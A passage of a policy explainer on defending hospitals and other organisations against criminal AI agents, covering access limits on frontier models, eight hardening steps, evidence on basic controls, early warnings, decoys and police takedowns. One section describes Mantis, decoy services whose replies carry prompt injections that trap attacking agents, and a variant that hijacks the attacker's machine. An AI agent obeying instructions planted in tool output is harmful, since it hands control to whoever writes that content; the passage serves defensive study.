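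On the other side, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says they help defenders. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says people can find and fix problems in open models because they can see them.

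Uren's claim was premature for building exploits, the most dangerous skill. GLM-5.2 had just beaten Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw, but Dennison said no open-weight model came close to Mythos at building exploits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench soon afterwards, so the lead lasted only a few months. Anthropic had expected many rivals to reach that level within six to 12 months.

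Zhuo and colleagues, who criticise existing safeguards, want defenders to build attacking agents because automated attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. They would still control who can use the most dangerous systems, confining the attacking agents to audited cyber ranges and using what they learn to train defence-only agents.

A short restriction is most justified when a model gains an ability that open-weight models lack, such as building reliable exploits. It is hard to justify for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because blocking those tasks mostly inconveniences defenders. Developers should therefore review their restrictions each time a stronger open-weight model appears. They should also publish their rules for giving defenders access and decide urgent requests within hours, since a hospital under attack cannot wait weeks for approval.

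## Blocking intrusions and disrupting criminal groups

Limiting access to models gives defenders a few months at best. System operators therefore have to plan for attackers with capable AI agents. Governments can also act against attackers by arresting them, seizing their servers or breaking into their systems.

### Eight steps for an operator

An agentic offensive framework is fast and cheap and learns immediately from its failures, according to the NCSC post that Martin summarises. The steps below combine the NCSC's eight-point plan, listed by Infosecurity Magazine, with advice from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. Steps that remove targets come first, because a service that is no longer online needs no patches or alarms.

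1. Make an inventory. The hospital lists every server, web address and supplier connection that outsiders can reach, and names an owner for each. The Australian centre advises repeating this check every day. The hospital has to find its forgotten systems before an agent does.
2. Take services off the internet. The hospital switches off what it doesn't need and restricts the rest to staff and partners where it can. An agent's speed is no help against a service it cannot connect to.
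3. Strengthen logins. CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as passkeys, and an end to older login methods. A passkey responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. Keys that programs use need short lifetimes and narrow permissions instead, because no person is there to confirm the login.
4. Patch quickly. The Australian centre would let patches for internet-facing services install automatically where a bad one is easy to reverse. It also asks boards to accept formally that these services will sometimes go down briefly as a result.
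5. Separate networks. Each internet-facing service should be cut off from the others and from the office network. An agent that takes over the booking portal then needs another flaw to reach patient records, and its failed attempts may give it away.
6. Limit requests. The NCSC recommends limits for each account, key and session, challenges that block automated visitors, and error messages that reveal nothing useful. These make an agent's many attempts slower and less informative.
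7. Set decoys and keep logs. A decoy is a fake password, file or server that no legitimate user would touch. CISA advises storing logs on a separate, tamper-protected system, so that an intruder who gains control of a server cannot erase the evidence.
8. Rehearse recovery. The Australian centre recommends testing backups and practising how to block network traffic and reset every password quickly. This limits the damage when an agent gets through.

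The NCSC also wants limits on account creation, because a request limit for each account protects a portal only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose an agent needs 20,000 requests to test every function of the booking portal. At 20 requests a second, it finishes in about 17 minutes. A limit of 60 requests a minute for each account stretches this to more than five and a half hours, but an agent that registers ten accounts needs only about 33 minutes.

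Some of these measures also hinder patients. Tests meant to stop bots can block people who use screen readers, so the hospital needs another way to book, such as a telephone line.

A hospital that cannot do everything at once could start with its most important entry points. Four days after the FBI's alert on ARTEX, the Cloud Security Alliance gathered more than 800 security chiefs and other specialists, some of whom had already suffered attacks. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* summarises the briefing. Attackers had got in through forgotten or acquired systems, sign-up and password-reset pages, keys in public code and flaws in other companies' products. The briefing recommends securing the entry points of the three most critical applications within a week. It also warns that logging and other defensive tools can fail under the volume of an automated attack,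 so the hospital should test them under load. Fastly sells protection against such traffic, but the hospital can test its existing tools without buying anything.

### Whether good practice would have stopped nearly everything

The NCSC judges that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its incident records support the claim that the weaknesses are old. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. The agency's annual review covers 337 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2026. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, none of the AI use the agency observed enabled a new class of attack.

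However, preventing every weakness is harder than showing that each one was preventable. Suppose a hospital has 400 exposed settings, accounts and keys, and its staff get each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. A human intruder with only an afternoon might miss the four or so mistakes expected, but an agent that tries everything probably will not. Removing 300 of the 400 items raises the chance of having no mistakes to about 37%, which is why the early steps in the list matter.

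Some attacks are also beyond the victim's control. A customer of LiteLLM or Optimizely could have configured its systems perfectly and still received malicious code from the supplier. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) warns that zero-days may be hard to prevent or detect, and advises organisations to assume that intruders will get in. The British judgement covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Martin reports that the agency expects future frameworks may put stealth first, and stealthy intrusions could have different causes from those that were noticed.

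Detection depends heavily on how well an organisation works. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two tests in which CISA staff attacked critical-infrastructure operators that had asked for an assessment. At one operator, they took over several workstations and gained wide privileges without the security team noticing. The other operator's team caught and isolated the first intrusion, and when CISA staff continued from a starting point inside the network, the team still intercepted part of the attack. Two volunteers are too few to judge the average operator by, but they show that official status as critical infrastructure does not guarantee basic competence.

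### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The best-known comparative evidence for basic controls comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate that the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) run together. It requires firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malware and prompt security updates. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites NCSC figures for 2022, in which certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK government has since given a figure of 92%.

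These numbers do not measure how many attacks the certificate prevents, because organisations choose to certify and the ones that do may already be more careful. Respondents to DSIT's survey thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so the certified group is unusual. But 35% of certified organisations gave government contracts as their main reason for joining, which suggests that some would not have joined otherwise.

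The difference is large enough that the scheme may have had a real effect, even if certified firms were already more careful. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 uncertified firms make a claim each year, compared with eight in every 10,000 certified firms, a 92% difference. If only 50 in 10,000 certified firms would have claimed without the scheme, the controls would still have cut claims by 84%. If only 20 would have claimed, the reduction would be 60%. Care alone could explain the whole difference only if certified firms would have been less than a twelfth as likely to claim as uncertified firms without the scheme.

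Claims can also differ for reasons unrelated to security. Eligible firms with an annual turnover under £20 million can receive £25,000 of insurance with the certificate. If the comparison includes firms that got their cover this way, some may have forgotten they were insured or decided a small claim was not worth making. DSIT considered measuring successful attacks directly but judged them too infrequent and under-reported.

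In an earlier study that DSIT cites, Such and colleagues (2015) examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet and judged that the five controls would mitigate 99% of them. They assessed the flaws on paper and assumed the controls were in place, so the study supports the choice of controls but does not show how well ordinary firms apply them.

Certification costs £1,894 on average for an organisation with fewer than ten staff and £31,459 for one with 250 or more. In November 2026 the British government announced a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the price of a new certificate for smaller firms. If more firms apply than the fund can support, the government could choose among them by lottery and compare later incidents at the funded and unfunded firms. This would separate the effect of the controls from differences between firms that seek certification and those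 that don't, and would cost little more than collecting the data.

StrategicRisk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* describes how the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matches its clients' claims to their answers about security, a method that finds only correlations. In the 2023 results, organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, according to Insurance Business. Prompt patching was the least common control, used by only 24% of the businesses. Marsh's 2025 results associate phishing-resistant login with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other multifactor login. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* links regular incident response rehearsals to a 13% lower likelihood of a serious incident.

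The smaller figures are not a good reason for a hospital to drop passkeys. The 9% compares one kind of multifactor login with another, not with a password alone. Much of the data also predates agentic offensive frameworks. Clients seeking insurance have a reason to overstate their security, which would make good controls look less effective than they are. Still, the strong result for automatic secure settings fits the NCSC's finding that such frameworks mostly exploit default passwords and configuration mistakes.

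### Warnings sent to likely victims

CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative collects tips from researchers and companies that spot ransomware gangs inside a network, sometimes before the victim does, then warns the victim before the gang locks the files. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the agency had sent more than 4,300 such warnings by August 2025, some in less than an hour. CISA had earlier counted more than 3,300, including more than 2,100 in 2024.

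CISA's warning programme may have prevented an estimated $9 billion in damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. CISA itself puts the likely savings at "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars". The $9 billion estimate is plausible only if most recipients would otherwise have suffered expensive attacks and most acted on the warning. Some recipients thought the call was a scam. To measure the effect, CISA could compare victims it reached within an hour with those it reached late or not at all, since it could not ethically withhold warnings from a randomly chosen group.

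Even an hour may be too long, because ransomware gangs can gain control of a whole network eight or nine minutes after getting in, according to DeGrazia. They often need more time to copy data and prepare the attack, however. The programme has also depended on a few people. Its lead, David Stern, resigned on 19 December 2025 rather than accept a forced move to another agency, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

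Britain's equivalent, Early Warning, alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment grew by 52% and that the service sent over 50 million events in 12 months. An event is a piece of suspicious data that matches a member's network, so the total is not a count of attacks or of attacks prevented. The service is still worth joining, because an organisation loses little by enrolling even if it never receives an alert.

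The evidence for vulnerability notices is better because researchers have tested them against a control group. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014) studied the response to a severe flaw in OpenSSL. They emailed the operators of some vulnerable networks and delayed the emails to others. About a week later, 39.5% of the notified operators had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of those not yet notified.

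*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of sending such notices for several other security problems. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best. But most recipients took no action, those who did often fixed only part of the problem, and reminders did not help. Notices cost little enough to justify these modest gains. A hospital can make itself easier to warn by publishing a security contact on its website, and can avoid the scam problem by finding out in advance who its national agency's staff are.

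### Decoys against people and AI agents

Decoys give early warning with few false alarms, because staff have no reason to open them. The hospital could leave a fake administrator's password in a configuration file and set its monitoring to raise an alarm when anyone tries it. The NCSC adds that decoys use up an agent's time and budget of attempts, and keep it away from real systems.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed an experiment with more than 130 professional penetration testers. The organisers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the testers that it might. Decoys most hindered the testers who knew about the deception. A hospital could therefore benefit from announcing that it uses decoys without revealing where they are. The testers had limited time and no criminal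 profit to gain, so a real gang might be more persistent.

Defenders can exploit AI agents' vulnerability to prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system of decoy services whose replies contain prompt injections. An attacking agent that reads one may follow the planted instructions and get stuck in an endless, useless task. The team reported that Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against automated attacks.

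That result came from 2024 models, and newer models resist prompt injection better. Attackers can also rewrite their software to ignore known decoys, and a draft Cloud Security Alliance briefing, described by Help Net Security, warns that deception has to change as the frameworks do. Still, Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents for about a month in autumn 2026, so agents in criminal use do interact with decoys. Amazon's records do not show how many real targets escaped attack because of the decoys.

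Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that tries to take over the attacker's computer. A hospital should not use it, because breaking into another computer is a crime in many countries, even in self-defence, and the computer may belong to another victim whose cloud account the attacker has stolen.

### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

Attackers can give an agent a target and accept whatever happens. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the NCSC, opens its *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works, whereas a defender usually knows how to stop an attack but must persuade colleagues that the remedy will not break something important.

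An attacker whose agent crashes a server may only have to find another target, but if a hospital's agent shuts down the pharmacy system by mistake, patients go without medicine. A new monitoring team also has to agree on legal terms and policies, then export data from live systems, before it can respond to an alert. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, unless defenders plan around these constraints.

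People alone do not work fast enough to block intrusions. Florian Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, a security software vendor, that found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

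The NCSC recommends ranking defensive actions by risk and automating the safest ones first. These are often tasks in which an AI system advises a person without touching the affected system. The Australian centre accepts automated action if it is approved in advance, narrow in scope and reversible.

If the hospital's staff log in 5,000 times a day and its software wrongly treats one login in 1,000 as an intrusion, it would act against five innocent people a day, or about 1,800 a year, to catch perhaps one or two intruders. Confirming a login with a passkey takes each person a few seconds, but an hour's lock-out would affect some doctors while they are treating patients. The software can safely do more when someone uses the fake password, because a false alarm is then very unlikely. It could cut off that account at once and leave the decision about the pharmacy system to a named manager.

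Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout similarly warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in medical and industrial settings the wrong defensive action can cause as much disruption as the attack. Cyber Shield is Britain's five-year programme for automated defence on a national scale. ITPro reports that the government has committed £60 million to its first phase. The NCSC supplies the platform and data, and companies build the tools.

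There are no results yet, and Chismon says researchers still have to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. For example, it would be useful to prove that an organisation knows every route its legitimate users connect by, because it could then safely block all the others. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the agents that broke into its systems, which is evidence for automated detection. The case offers less support for automated response, because the intruders were active for about two and a half days.

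The FBI's Countershift campaign, which runs from 30 November 2026 to 1 March 2027, puts the same issue first on its list. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the campaign advises deciding in advance which protections can act automatically and who can approve an interruption to an essential service. A hospital therefore needs a manager with the authority to disconnect systems available at any hour.

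The campaign's other aims are securing programs' keys, trusted software, AI systems and identity checks, and keeping services running during an attack. Caputo (2026) reports in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* that the FBI hopes to reduce its growing caseload, because most businesses currently meet its local office only after a breach. Countershift offers advice and support, and does not itself attack criminals' systems. It has run for less than a week, so it has no results to assess.

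### How long takedowns last

Police disrupt criminal groups by arresting members and seizing their servers, web addresses or money. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, argues in FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) that an operation's effects last longer if it hits people, infrastructure, money and tools together.

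The best measurements are of attack-for-hire sites, which charge customers to flood a chosen website with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Closing a single site reduced attacks only briefly, and publicised court cases had no consistent effect, but a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 worked better. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of seizures. Over half the sites from the first wave returned, typically within a day, and every site from the second returned, typically within two days. The new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visitors, but customers could switch to competing sites.

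| Operation | Measured effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018: attack-for-hire sites seized, with arrests | Attacks fell by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| December 2022: first later wave of seizures | Attacks fell by 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| May 2023: second later wave | Minimal | – |
| February 2024: LockBit's servers and site seized | Its monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73% | The group released a new version in September 2025 |

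LockBit was the most active ransomware group when Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over its systems. It rented its software to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. The police used the group's website to publish information about it, showed that it had kept data it had promised to delete, and later named its alleged leader. LockBit opened a new site within a week, but the agency counted 69 active affiliates in May 2024, down from 194.

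The police had damaged the trust on which LockBit's business depended, and a new server could not restore it. However, the 73% fall is the agency's own figure and covers attacks by only one group, and many affiliates moved to competitors such as RansomHub. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by 35% in 2024, to about $814 million. LockBit's takedown can explain only part of that fall, because police had disrupted another large group shortly before and more victims were refusing to pay.

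Withdrawing a tool does little once criminals have copies. The developer of ARTEX withdrew its code on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, but The Vanguard USA reports that the tool has continued to spread through copies and a commercial version. Police can do more by targeting what criminals cannot easily copy, such as their reputation, their money and the central servers they depend on.

Hackers who work for states are harder to discourage. In August 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of web addresses behind QScan and QTRouter, two platforms used by a Chinese group. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*, QScan automatically infected thousands of internet-connected devices, and QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through them to hide its origin. The group had been active since at least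 2018 and tried and failed to break into a hospital as recently as March 2026. China's embassy said its government opposes all cyberattacks.

Seizing the addresses cuts the hackers off from their platforms, but they can build new ones. The case of Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, suggests how quickly they can do so. In September 2024 the FBI disabled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices that the company controlled. The US imposed sanctions in 2025 and the EU followed in March 2026. Yet in October 2026 the FBI seized two more of the company's hacking tools, as TRT Haber's *FBI, Çin bağlantılı bilgisayar korsanlarının araçlarına el koydu* reports. A company with a government as its customer can replace its equipment and has little to fear from a foreign arrest warrant. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* describes an October 2026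 advisory that lists healthcare among the sectors the company's clients had attacked.

### Bystanders and retaliation

Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 that allows the state to act before an attack succeeds. The government may analyse data about internet traffic that crosses the country's borders, such as addresses and times, but not the content of messages. Police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, may enter and disable servers used for attacks, including servers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve this in advance. The law takes effect in stages until 2027, so it is too early to measure its results.

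Bystanders are at risk mainly because attackers rarely use their own machines. The police may disable a server that belongs to a hospital whose cloud account the attackers have stolen, which could stop the hospital's work. Seizing web addresses can also harm bystanders. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order for 22 addresses belonging to No-IP, an American internet service, because criminals were using some of them. No-IP said the seizure cut off about 1.8 million legitimate customers. Microsoft had intended to pass on harmless traffic, but its systems could not handle the volume.

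Entering a server in another country without permission can also provoke that country's government, especially if the attackers work for it. Prior approval by an independent body reduces the risk of a careless decision, but it takes time, and AI agents can finish an intrusion in a few hours. Approving types of action in advance and reviewing their use soon afterwards would be faster but leave more room for mistakes, so it suits reversible measures, such as temporarily blocking a server's traffic, better than irreversible ones, such as deleting its data.

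Criminals may retaliate against people who had no part in the operation. After the FBI disrupted ALPHV, another ransomware group, in December 2023, the group's administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. In February 2024 US agencies reported that healthcare was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the group had named since mid-December, which they said was probably a response to the operation. That month an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, and disrupted pharmacies across the US. The affiliate might have attacked anyway, but police planning a takedown should warn hospitals when it begins and have staff ready to help them.
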